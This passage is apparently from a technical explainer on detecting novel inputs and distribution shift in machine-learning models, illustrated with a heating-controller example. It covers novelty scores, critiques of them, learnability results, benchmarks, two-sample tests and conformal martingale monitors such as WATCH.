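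One of the inputs was specific humidity, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. Warm air can hold more vapour, so values in the warm climate were well above those in the training data. The researchers replaced it with relative humidity, which divides the amount of vapour by the maximum possible at that temperature. Relative humidity mostly stays between 0 and 1 in both climates.

In the warm tropics, this change alone cut the mean squared error by a factor of five to ten. They also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, and adjusted the heat carried by evaporation for the dryness of the air near the surface. With all three changes, the error was within about 25% of the error of a network trained in the warm climate.

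The changes were less successful when the test planet also had continents. For a network trained on the cold ocean planet, they reduced the mean squared error on a cold planet with continents from 1,098 to 297 W²/m⁴, but a simple linear regression without the changes had an error of 242. Adding standard techniques against overfitting reduced the network's error to 224.

A new input helps if it has a similar distribution in both settings and the same relationship to the outcome. The second condition is essential, because almost any variable can be rescaled to fit the old range. In the heating example, a radiator's heat output depends mainly on how much warmer the water is than the room, so a model of the radiators alone could use this difference as its input. With 35 °C water and a 20 °C room, the difference is 15 °C, the same as on the mildest days in the boiler house, so the heat pump's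 reading at −10 °C is now inside the boundary.

If the radiators and the flow of water are unchanged, the model can correctly predict that the radiators give off about as much heat as on a mild day, which is 1 kW in the box model. The house loses 6 kW at −10 °C, so heating it with 35 °C water in such weather would require much larger radiators or underfloor heating. With those, the same 15 °C difference delivers far more heat than the model predicts, and the new input doesn't provide the warning that the original supply temperature would have given.

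## Judging whether a single input is novel

Distances between raw readings work well for a boiler, because an engineer can pick the two or three temperatures that matter, but badly for photographs, because two pictures of the same cat can differ in almost every pixel. A trained network converts each photograph into a few hundred internal numbers, called features, and computes its output from them. Many novelty scores use the features or the output, and others come from a separate model trained on the same data.

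### Scores for classifiers

A classifier computes a number z_k for each class k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The simplest novelty score uses the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

S(x) = 1 − max_k p(k | x)

This score is high when the model is unsure which class to choose. The softmax step discards the overall size of the logits, since adding 5 to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The energy score keeps that information:

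E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Energy is high when no class has a large logit, so it measures how weakly the input matches all of the classes together.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features e(x) instead of the output. If μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes, the score is

M(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

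M measures how far an input's features are from those of the nearest familiar class. With a single feature, M is the square of the number of standard deviations between the input and the nearest class average.

These scores can disagree completely. Suppose the boiler house has a classifier that detects open windows from how much the room warms in the first half hour of heating. In the training data, the room warmed by 1.6 °C on average with the windows closed and by 1.0 °C with a window open. The standard deviation was 0.15 °C in both cases, and there were equal numbers of mornings of each kind. If x is the warming in °C, a well-fitted classifier could use a logit of 13.3(x − 1.3) for "closed" and the negative of that for "open". In the box model, the heat pump warms a 17 °C room by only about 0.25 °C in half an hour when it is 0 °C outside.

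| Warming in half an hour | Classifier's answer | MSP score | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 °C, boiler, windows closed | Closed | 0.0003 | −4.0 | 0 |
| 1.3 °C, boiler, ambiguous morning | Undecided | 0.5 | −0.7 | 4 |
| 0.25 °C, heat pump, windows closed | Open | 7 × 10⁻¹³ | −14.0 | 25 |

MSP and energy both rank the heat pump as the most familiar of the three, because its reading is far from the boundary between "open" and "closed" and this classifier becomes more confident with distance from that boundary. The Mahalanobis score ranks the heat pump as the most novel, because its reading is five standard deviations from the nearest average. The ambiguous morning is unusual but familiar, yet MSP gives it the highest possible novelty score for two classes.

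### Scores for models that predict numbers

A controller that predicts a room temperature has no classes, so MSP and energy do not apply to it directly. Applying them to another kind of output can reverse their meaning. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tests novelty detection in survival prediction, where a model estimates how a patient's risk changes over time and produces one logit per time interval. Many scores for classifiers assume that larger logits mean a more familiar input. But in a representative test with altered scan settings, the unfamiliar scans had higher logits on average than the familiar ones.

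The Mahalanobis distance needs only a small change, from one average per class to a single average for all the training data. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) suggest the same change for their own feature-based score in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, though they tested it only on classifiers.

An ensemble is a set of M models trained on the same task with different random starting points or different samples of the data. For numerical predictions, their disagreement is the variance

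D(x) = (1/M) Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

where f̄ is their average prediction. For classifiers, the usual measure subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy H of their averaged probabilities:

D(x) = H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ)

If every member gives an ambiguous input a 50% chance of each class, D is zero. If half the members give one class a 100% chance and the other half give the other class a 100% chance, D is log 2, its maximum for two classes. D can therefore distinguish an ambiguous input from one on which the training data did not constrain the models to agree, which MSP cannot do.

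A Gaussian process is a model that predicts an outcome from the outcomes of similar training inputs. It also gives a variance for each prediction:

v(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k_x

In this formula, k is a kernel, k_x contains the similarities between x and the training inputs, K contains the similarities among the training inputs, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The first term is the variance before any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. The boiler records of water and outdoor temperature lie on a straight line, and the heat pump's reading of 35 °C water at −10 °C outdoors is far from it. With both variables measured in standard deviations and a kernel width of 1, the variance at the heat pump's reading is still 99.6% of its value without data. With a width of 2, it is 75%, so the score depends heavily on the kernel width.

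A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs, and its score for an input x is −log p(x). The score is high for inputs to which the model assigns low probability, whether or not they are difficult for the controller. The kernel densities in the previous section are simple generative models, while image models use large neural networks.

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, include the prediction in the likelihood. They train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and outcomes, and then calculate the likelihood of a new input together with the main model's prediction for it:

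log p(x, ŷ) = log p(x) + log p(ŷ | x)

A low likelihood means that the input is rare, the prediction is unusual for that input, or both. In tests that included waves, fluid flow and humidity forecasts, low likelihood was associated with large errors. Raonić and colleagues derive a formula for this relationship but describe it as heuristic.

| Score | What a high value means | Suitable for a predicted temperature? |
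|---|---|---|
| MSP | The model is unsure which class fits | No |
| Energy | No class fits strongly | No |
| Mahalanobis distance | The features are far from the training features | Yes, with one average |
| Ensemble disagreement | Models trained on the same task predict different outcomes | Yes |
| Gaussian process variance | The training inputs say little about this one | Yes |
| Negative log likelihood | The input is rare | Yes |
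| Joint negative log likelihood | The input and prediction are a rare pair | Yes |

None of these scores can detect the heat pump at six on the first morning, when the readings are familiar and there is no outcome yet. The ensemble members were all trained on data from the boiler, so they all predict that the room will reach 20 °C. The joint likelihood is also high, because that prediction was correct for the boiler.

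### Li and colleagues' argument against these scores

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the trouble with most of these scores goes deeper than the choice of formula. Their argument concerns classifiers trained only on familiar classes, and has five premises:

1. A novelty detector should determine whether an input came from a different source than the training data.
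2. A classifier only has to tell the familiar classes apart, so it need not learn the features that would reveal a new class.
3. If a new class and a familiar class have the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them.
4. Even if some features do differ, a developer needs examples of the novel inputs to know which ones, and irrelevant features distort the distance.
5. Uncertainty about a label is not evidence of a different source, because familiar inputs can be ambiguous and novel inputs can strongly resemble one familiar class.

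They conclude that both feature-based and output-based scores make errors that a better formula cannot remove. They do not claim that detection is inherently hard. Dogs look different from trucks and cars, but training a network only on trucks and cars does not require it to learn the features that distinguish dogs.

Their clearest evidence for the second and third premises comes from a small experiment. They trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. This shows that the failure can happen, but a network with only three classes needs unusually few features, so the result is weak evidence of how often it happens in larger models.

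Li and colleagues tested four larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from novel photographs using each network's features. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it would need the novel photographs in advance. Even so, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder novel images. With a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect.

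The experiment shows that some of the information was missing or hard to use. Li and colleagues go too far in calling the shortfall irreducible, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

They tested the fourth premise by using the novel images to choose the best features for the Mahalanobis score. They compressed the features to 32, 64, 128 or 256 combinations and kept the number that worked best. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features differed by dataset. In one network, the best 32 combinations for detecting new object classes made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs. A developer who does not know what the novel inputs will look like cannot make this choice. The same problem arose with the boiler's water temperature, which a model could ignore because it followed from the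 weather.

For the fifth premise, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that show several objects and so could have more than one correct label. The networks' predictions on these familiar images were unusually uncertain, and output-based scores separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Striped textures were novel, but the networks' predictions on them were as confident as on familiar images, so detection was close to chance.

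The paper also reports high confidence on novel text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on familiar examples. With thresholds that accepted 95% of those examples as familiar, the output-based scores also accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second collection, SNLI. However, SNLI uses the same three labels and the model's confident answers there may be correct, so this is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

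### Ensembles, generative models and novel training examples

Li and colleagues also criticize the usual remedies, including the use of disagreement among plausible models to measure novelty. As a model receives more familiar data, the range of parameter values that fit the data shrinks, so plausible models disagree less. By this measure, novel inputs would look less novel as the training set grew. In an experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made an uncertainty-based detector worse.

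That experiment varied only the last layer of the network, which has a fixed number of parameters. By contrast, if a Gaussian process keeps the same kernel width, more boiler records along the same straight line would hardly lower its variance at the heat pump's reading. The criticism therefore applies more to some uncertainty methods than to others.

Generative models avoid the problem of missing features, because they model the whole input. But a low p(x) does not establish that x came from another source. By Bayes' rule, that depends on the ratio

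p(x | novel) / p(x)

and the training data contain no information about the numerator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel inputs from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model of the familiar inputs has mean 0 and treats inputs as more novel the further they are from 0 in either direction. Its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model with a mean far below 0 treats larger values as more novel, and has an AUROC of 0.921.

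The wrong model does better only because the novel inputs happen to be on the right. If their mean were −2, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855. A developer who doesn't know which side the novel inputs will fall on should prefer the correct model. The example mainly shows that every detector relies on some assumption about the novel inputs.

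A developer can try to supply that assumption by training on examples of novel inputs. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "novel" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble detecting hamsters and mice. A related method trains the network to be uncertain about a broad collection of outside images. It improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes when conditions such as image quality changed. That loss could outweigh the benefit for a controller that should keep working through an unusually cold week.

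### Novelty or error

Perhaps the best reply to Li and colleagues is to reject their first premise. A householder wants to know whether the bedroom will be cold, and it matters little whether the controller has data from similar mornings. The one-hour rule works at −15 °C without data from such weather, but it fails on familiar mornings after an early night.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that safety monitors should reject wrong predictions, and that novelty is only a stand-in for error. To test the stand-in, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every novel image and accepts every familiar one. In 18 tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The errors it missed were on familiar images. When the novelty was blur, brightness changes or pixelation, it caught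 fewer errors and also rejected many correct predictions.

The share of a classifier's errors that a novelty detector catches depends on how common novel images are in the test. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on familiar images and always wrong on novel ones. A perfect novelty detector catches 95% of its errors if half the images are novel, but only 69% if a tenth of them are.

A detector can also be good at one task and useless at the other. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the detectors. KNN uses the distance to the nearest training features, and GRAM uses statistics from many layers of the network.

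| Detector | Wrong against correct predictions, familiar images only | Novel against correctly classified images | Novel against misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| KNN | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM does no better than chance at finding errors among familiar images, but it detects novel images equally well whether or not the classifier is right. MSP finds errors well but confuses many of them with novel images. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same confusion in classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. Low-confidence errors made up 93.2% of all errors on familiar inputs, and their scores overlapped with those of novel inputs.

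This overlap does no harm if a developer only wants to catch errors, because both kinds of input should be rejected. Simple scores may then be enough. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that careful evaluations have found that elaborate scores rarely beat MSP and similar baselines at detecting wrong predictions. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods optimised for novelty detection generally do worse at this task.

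The reply works best when the classes stay the same and only the conditions change, because the model may still be right. It does not help much with new classes, because a network without a dog class is wrong about every dog. If it confidently labels a dog a cat, both the error and the novelty go undetected. Distinguishing ambiguous inputs from novel ones also helps in deciding what to do next, since an ambiguous but familiar morning may call for a cautious setting, while a new kind of input may call for new training data.

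### When detection is learnable

Another reply is that novelty detection can work if the familiar and novel inputs meet certain conditions. Theorists study this by assuming that a detector learns only from familiar inputs, but later receives a mixture in which a share π is novel. Its risk is

R = (1 − π) R_in + π R_out

where R_in is the share of familiar inputs it rejects and R_out is the share of novel inputs it accepts. Detection is learnable for a set of possible situations if one algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable risk in each of them, given enough familiar data. Learnable therefore does not mean accurate, since the lowest achievable risk may itself be high.

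Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs for every possible pair of familiar and novel distributions. One reason is that the two distributions can overlap. For example, a reading of 17 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors occurs in both example houses. The best detector accepts this reading if nearly all readings come from the boiler house and rejects it if nearly all come from the heat-pump house. Records from the boiler house do not show which house most readings will come from.

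Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, detection can be unlearnable, however flexible the detector is. Any finite set of records leaves gaps, and both familiar and novel inputs could lie in them. A detector that accepts inputs in the gaps may admit nearly all novel inputs, while one that rejects them may exclude nearly all familiar ones.

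Further assumptions can solve this problem. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two levels of success. At the weaker level, some amount of data is always enough, but that amount depends on the unknown distribution. At the stronger level, a developer can calculate in advance how many records will be enough. All the cases in the table assume that familiar and novel inputs do not overlap.

| Additional assumption | Can enough data always solve it? | Can the developer know how much in advance? |
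|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Novel inputs are at least a known distance from familiar ones | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The density of familiar or novel inputs changes only gradually | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The familiar region is convex | Not with two or more variables | Not with two or more variables |
| The familiar region is convex and the inputs have a density | Yes | Not with two or more variables |

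When the known distance is τ, the algorithm accepts everything within τ of a training record. With τ = 1 in the scaled units used for the boiler records, it would accept the boiler on a −15 °C morning (0.94 from the nearest record) and reject the heat pump's cool water at −10 °C (2.36 away). The theorem guarantees this result only if no novel input can be closer than 1 to a familiar one. The developer can't confirm that from the records and has to know it from engineering.

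The "gradual" case has a precise meaning. The density f must satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ C ‖x − x′‖^γ

for known constants C and γ, so it cannot jump at the edge of its region. If the familiar inputs have such a density, few of them lie near the edge, and a detector can reject the edge at little cost. Convexity alone fails because nearly all familiar inputs could lie exactly on a circle. A new point on the circle is then always outside the convex hull of the earlier ones.

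Fang and colleagues also prove that if inputs can take only finitely many values, and familiar and novel values do not overlap, a sufficiently flexible detector can succeed, for instance by memorising every familiar value. A thermostat that rounds to 0.1 °C has finitely many possible readings. But a model that takes 96 such readings has far more possible inputs than any house could produce, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

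They conclude that developers should not expect one detector to work everywhere, but that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from the training data. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' argument, because the theorems concern distances between whichever inputs the detector receives. If cats and dogs are far apart as photographs but a network gives them the same features, the guarantee for photographs does not carry over to a detector that uses only those features.

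### Benchmark results for near and far novelty

OpenOOD is a widely used benchmark for comparing detectors on images. *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near novelty as new classes in a similar style, and far novelty as new classes in an obviously different style. For a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, near novelty might be photographs of other objects, and far novelty might be handwritten digits. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) notes that the two are hard to separate for ImageNet because its 1,000 classes are so diverse, but finds that near novelty is often much harder to detect than far novelty.

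In March 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues compared detectors on ImageNet using ResNet-50, an older design that processes images with small local filters, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
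| Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SCALE | 0.81 | 0.97 | Not given | Not given |
| Bounding boxes | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Relative Mahalanobis corrects the distance for features that vary widely across all classes. ASH and SCALE adjust the network's internal activity before computing a score. Yahiaoui and colleagues' own bounding-box detector groups similar training images, records the range of each internal quantity within a group, and counts how many quantities of a new image are outside those ranges.

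Far novelty is easier to detect in nearly every case. SCALE has the best results for ResNet-50, but a threshold that catches 95% of the near-novel images also flags 60% of the familiar ones. A threshold that catches 95% of the far-novel images flags 17% of the familiar ones. The choice of network can matter more than the choice of score. ASH is almost perfect on far novelty with ResNet-50 but close to chance with the transformer, whereas the plain Mahalanobis distance does much better with the transformer than with ResNet-50.

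Krumpl and colleagues found that a detector's performance also depends on how the network was trained, even when the network's design stays the same. The kind of novelty explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and training method explained 21%. SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between networks, while GRAM's were steadier. Detectors worked no better on average, and often slightly worse, on networks that classified familiar images more accurately than the standard version. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) also describes detector rankings as unstable across datasets, network designs and training methods. Developers therefore have to test detectors on the model they will deploy.

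Some poor results come from mistakes in the tests. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The model had been trained on memos, the supposedly novel class, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

The problem that Li and colleagues describe remained after the correction. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier with access to novel examples separated them from familiar ones with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. For one class, online discussions about Macintosh hardware, the classifier reached 0.88 while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

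Tests on photographs of new objects are a poor guide to how these scores would work in a heating system, where the sensors stay the same but the operating conditions change. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) includes a closer test, in which models trained on time series from one operating condition received data from another. Classifier confidence detected the change with an average AUROC of 0.528. A score based on distance to typical patterns in the training data reached 0.666, but flagged 72% of familiar inputs when set to catch 95% of the changed ones. At that rate, a heating controller that checked its inputs every 15 minutes would raise about 69 false alarms a day.

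## Testing whether the inputs as a whole have changed

Suppose one day in ten was colder than −5 °C in the training winter, and one day in five is that cold in the new setting. Each cold day still resembles days in the training data, so a novelty score for single inputs is unlikely to flag it. Only the frequency of cold days has changed, and that frequency also varies by chance. At the old rate, a 30-day period has three cold days on average, but it has six or more about 7% of the time. A 90-day period has nine on average, and it has 18 or more only about 0.3% of the time. Both percentages assume, unrealistically, that each day's weather is independent of the day before.

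An engineer who counts cold days has to know in advance that cold days matter. Two-sample tests can detect many kinds of difference between the old and new readings. The null hypothesis is that both sets of readings come from the same distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if that hypothesis is true.

### Two-sample tests

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single variable. For every temperature z, it calculates the share of old readings at or below z, F_old(z), and the same share of new readings, F_new(z). The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

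D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

With a very large training set and n new readings, D exceeds about 1.36/√n only 5% of the time if nothing has changed. If the share of cold days rises from 10% to 20% and the distribution otherwise keeps its shape, the true gap is 0.1, and the threshold falls to that level after about 185 days. Counting cold days would detect this change much sooner, but it would miss a change in mild weather.

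For several variables, an engineer can run the KS test on each one and apply the Bonferroni correction. With K variables and an overall false alarm rate of α, the engineer concludes that the inputs have changed if at least one p-value is below α/K. For 14 variables and a rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.36%.

Testing each variable separately can't detect a change in how the variables combine. If a wiring fault reversed the boiler's settings, it would send 35 °C water when it was −10 °C outside and 70 °C water when it was 15 °C. The 26 records of outdoor and water temperature would still contain exactly the same values for each variable, so D would be zero for both.

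The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole readings. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), a similarity that falls with distance:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both samples come from the same distribution, readings are as similar across the samples as within them, and the estimate is close to zero. With the reversed settings, many new readings are far from every old one, so the last term shrinks and MMD² grows. A permutation test pools the readings, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD² many times. The p-value is the share of these divisions with an MMD² at least as large as that of the original samples.

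A third option is to train a classifier to tell old readings from new ones. It learns from half of each sample and makes predictions for the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. If it classifies 120 of 200 held-out readings correctly, the binomial distribution gives a p-value of about 0.3%. The readings it most confidently assigns to the new sample also help an engineer see what has changed.

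*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested all three approaches on small images altered with noise, rotation, missing classes and other changes. The table gives the share of shifts each approach detected at a 5% significance level. The figures for KS and MMD are for the best-performing way of compressing the images.

| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
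| KS on each output of an image classifier, with Bonferroni | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not tested |
| Classifier for old against new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The separate KS tests did about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction, which surprised the researchers. The size of the shift affected detection more than the choice of test did. With 100 images, the KS approach detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones.

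Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on census records with 14 variables. When the data had not changed, the population stability index, a comparison of histograms common in credit scoring, raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Its usual threshold of 0.2 is the same for every sample size, although chance differences are larger in small samples. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rarely raised false alarms, but with default settings it also missed nearly every shift that Singh introduced into the age variable. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days.

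The KS false alarm counts are hard to interpret. They are well under one day in 30, but a test at the 5% level should raise false alarms on an average of 1.5 days in 30. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables show the same counts with and without it.

### Tests that can run continuously

A monitor has to test repeatedly to find a change early. If it runs a test at significance level α = 5% on independent data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%. As *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) explains, the expected time to a false alarm is about 1/α tests, or 20 days here. This formula does not hold if each test reuses most of the previous day's data, because consecutive results are correlated.

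Conformal test martingales avoid the problem by accumulating evidence over the whole stream. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, describe them as a bet against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each new reading a score, such as its distance to the nearest training record.
2. Convert the score to a p-value, the share of scores so far that are at least as high, breaking ties at random.
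3. Starting with a capital of 1, multiply it after each reading by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1 to bet on small p-values, 1 to bet on large ones, or 0 not to bet.
4. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches a threshold c.

If the readings are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The factor in step 3 then averages 1, so no betting strategy can expect a profit. Ville's inequality turns this into a guarantee:

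P(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

With a threshold of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. If the distribution changes so that every p-value is near 0.1, a bet with ε = −1 multiplies the capital by about 1.4 at each reading and reaches 100 after about 14 readings. Nobody knows in advance which bet will win, so Vovk and colleagues divide the capital among the three values of ε and move a little of it between them at every step.

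One test used models that predict the quality rating of wine. The training and calibration data came from white wines, and the stream then changed to red. With a threshold of 100, a martingale based on distance to the training data raised an alarm after a median of 29 red wines. Martingales based on signed prediction errors took between 55 and 156, depending on the model. However, the distance-based martingale would have raised the same alarm for a model that rated red wines perfectly.

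A martingale that starts on the first day usually loses capital while nothing changes, and has to win it back after a change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the resulting delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their detector starts a new bet at every reading and combines the results. For a change after T readings, its delay is approximately

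log T / KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish the new distribution from the old. For two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and means δ apart, KL is δ²/(2σ²). If the mean moves by 1.2 standard deviations after 10,000 independent readings, the formula gives a delay of about 13 readings. In one simulation with a shift of this size, the new detector was up to about 350 times as fast as the original. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that no detector with the same guarantee can do better in the limit of late changes, within the class of problems they consider.

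An owner who can tolerate an occasional false alarm may prefer to control the average run length, which is the expected time until the first false alarm. If the average run length must be at least γ readings, the delay is about log γ / KL. A finite average run length means that a false alarm is certain to happen eventually, whereas Ville's inequality limits the chance that one ever happens. The average can also be long even when early false alarms are common, so Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also guarantee that the chance of a false alarm within the first m readings is at most m/γ.

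### WATCH

These martingales react to any change in the distribution, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor that adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm only if the adaptation fails. The monitor runs two martingales side by side. One uses only the inputs, while the main one uses the size of the model's residuals and therefore needs measured outcomes.

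When the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate the ratio P_deploy(x)/P_train(x). The main martingale then calculates weighted p-values:

p = Σᵢ wᵢ [1(vᵢ > v_new) + u · 1(vᵢ = v_new)]

Here vᵢ is the size of an earlier residual, wᵢ is proportional to the estimated ratio for its input, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The sum includes the new reading, and the weights add up to 1. If cold days go from 10% to 20% of all days, a residual from an earlier cold day gets 2.25 times the weight of one from an earlier day that wasn't cold. Large residuals on cold days then no longer produce unusually small p-values just because cold days are more common.

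An alarm from the main martingale means that P(y | x) has changed or that the estimated weights are wrong, for instance because the new inputs lie outside the training data. Prinster and colleagues use the input martingale to decide between these explanations. They diagnose concept shift if it has detected no change in the inputs, and otherwise a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct.

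In a test on medical expenditure data, the inputs shifted after the first 500 of 3,000 readings without making the predictions less reliable. A standard martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted one did not. On brightened photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for mild changes but did raise one when 70% of the images had the strongest brightening.

Prinster and colleagues also measured how long WATCH took to detect concept shift, and compared this with the time taken by an earlier method that tracks how often outcomes fall outside the predicted range. The table gives the average delay, measured in number of readings.

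| Data | WATCH, at most 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Earlier method, same limit | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Earlier method, same run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times as fast under the strict limit on false alarms. With the looser limit, most of that advantage disappears, and on the bicycle data there is no clear difference.

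In the heat-pump house, the residual at seven on the first morning fits concept shift, but by nine the inputs are novel as well. If the input martingale also monitors those later readings, it will detect a change, and WATCH may report an extreme covariate shift even though the cause is new equipment.

### Correlated readings and seasons

The guarantees above require independent or exchangeable readings, and hourly temperatures are neither. Suppose the training temperatures have a standard deviation of 6 °C, and a week of 168 hourly readings averages 4 °C warmer than the training data. If the readings were independent, the standard error of the weekly average would be 6/√168, or 0.46 °C, and the difference of 8.6 standard errors would be very strong evidence of a shift.

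Outdoor temperature changes slowly, however. Let the correlation between one hour and the next be ρ = 0.98, and let it fall by the same factor for each further hour. The number of independent readings that would determine the average equally well is about

n_eff = n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) = 168 × 0.02/1.98 ≈ 1.7

The standard error is then 6/√1.7, or 4.6 °C, so the difference is only 0.9 standard errors. The week was mild, but not unusually so. The formula is an approximation for long streams, but an exact calculation for one week leads to the same conclusion, with 2.4 independent readings and a difference of 1.0 standard errors.

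The monitor would need about 12 weeks of readings for a lasting difference of 4 °C to reach three standard errors. Continuous monitoring takes longer. If the readings were independent, the KL divergence per reading would be 4²/(2 × 6²), or 0.22, but correlation divides the information in each hourly reading by 99. With an average of γ = 10,000 hours between false alarms, dividing log γ by this reduced KL divergence gives a delay of about 24 weeks. Taking readings more often would hardly help, because the extra readings would be almost identical to their neighbours.

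Martingales are just as vulnerable. A warm spell can produce p-values near 0.1 for many hours in a row, and less than a day of such readings is enough to take the capital from near 1 past a threshold of 100. In a later version of their paper, Prinster and colleagues added a condition missing from the original theory, which is that each reading may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. They say the omission does not affect their experiments or practical claims. Hourly temperatures violate the condition because the latest reading predicts the next one much better than a reading from last week does.

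This problem is serious in real data. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports tests of drift detectors whose alarm thresholds were calibrated on shuffled data. On two real data streams in their original order, the false alarm rate was between 68% and 99%. Correcting the test statistics for correlation removed only part of the excess, because the average also drifted. Calibrating the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but left the detectors almost unable to find the changes the researchers had introduced.

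An engineer could instead treat each week as a single reading. A winter from January to March contains about 13 weeks, so even a week warmer than all of them has a conformal p-value of 1/14, or 7%. One winter is too little data to show that a mild week is abnormal.

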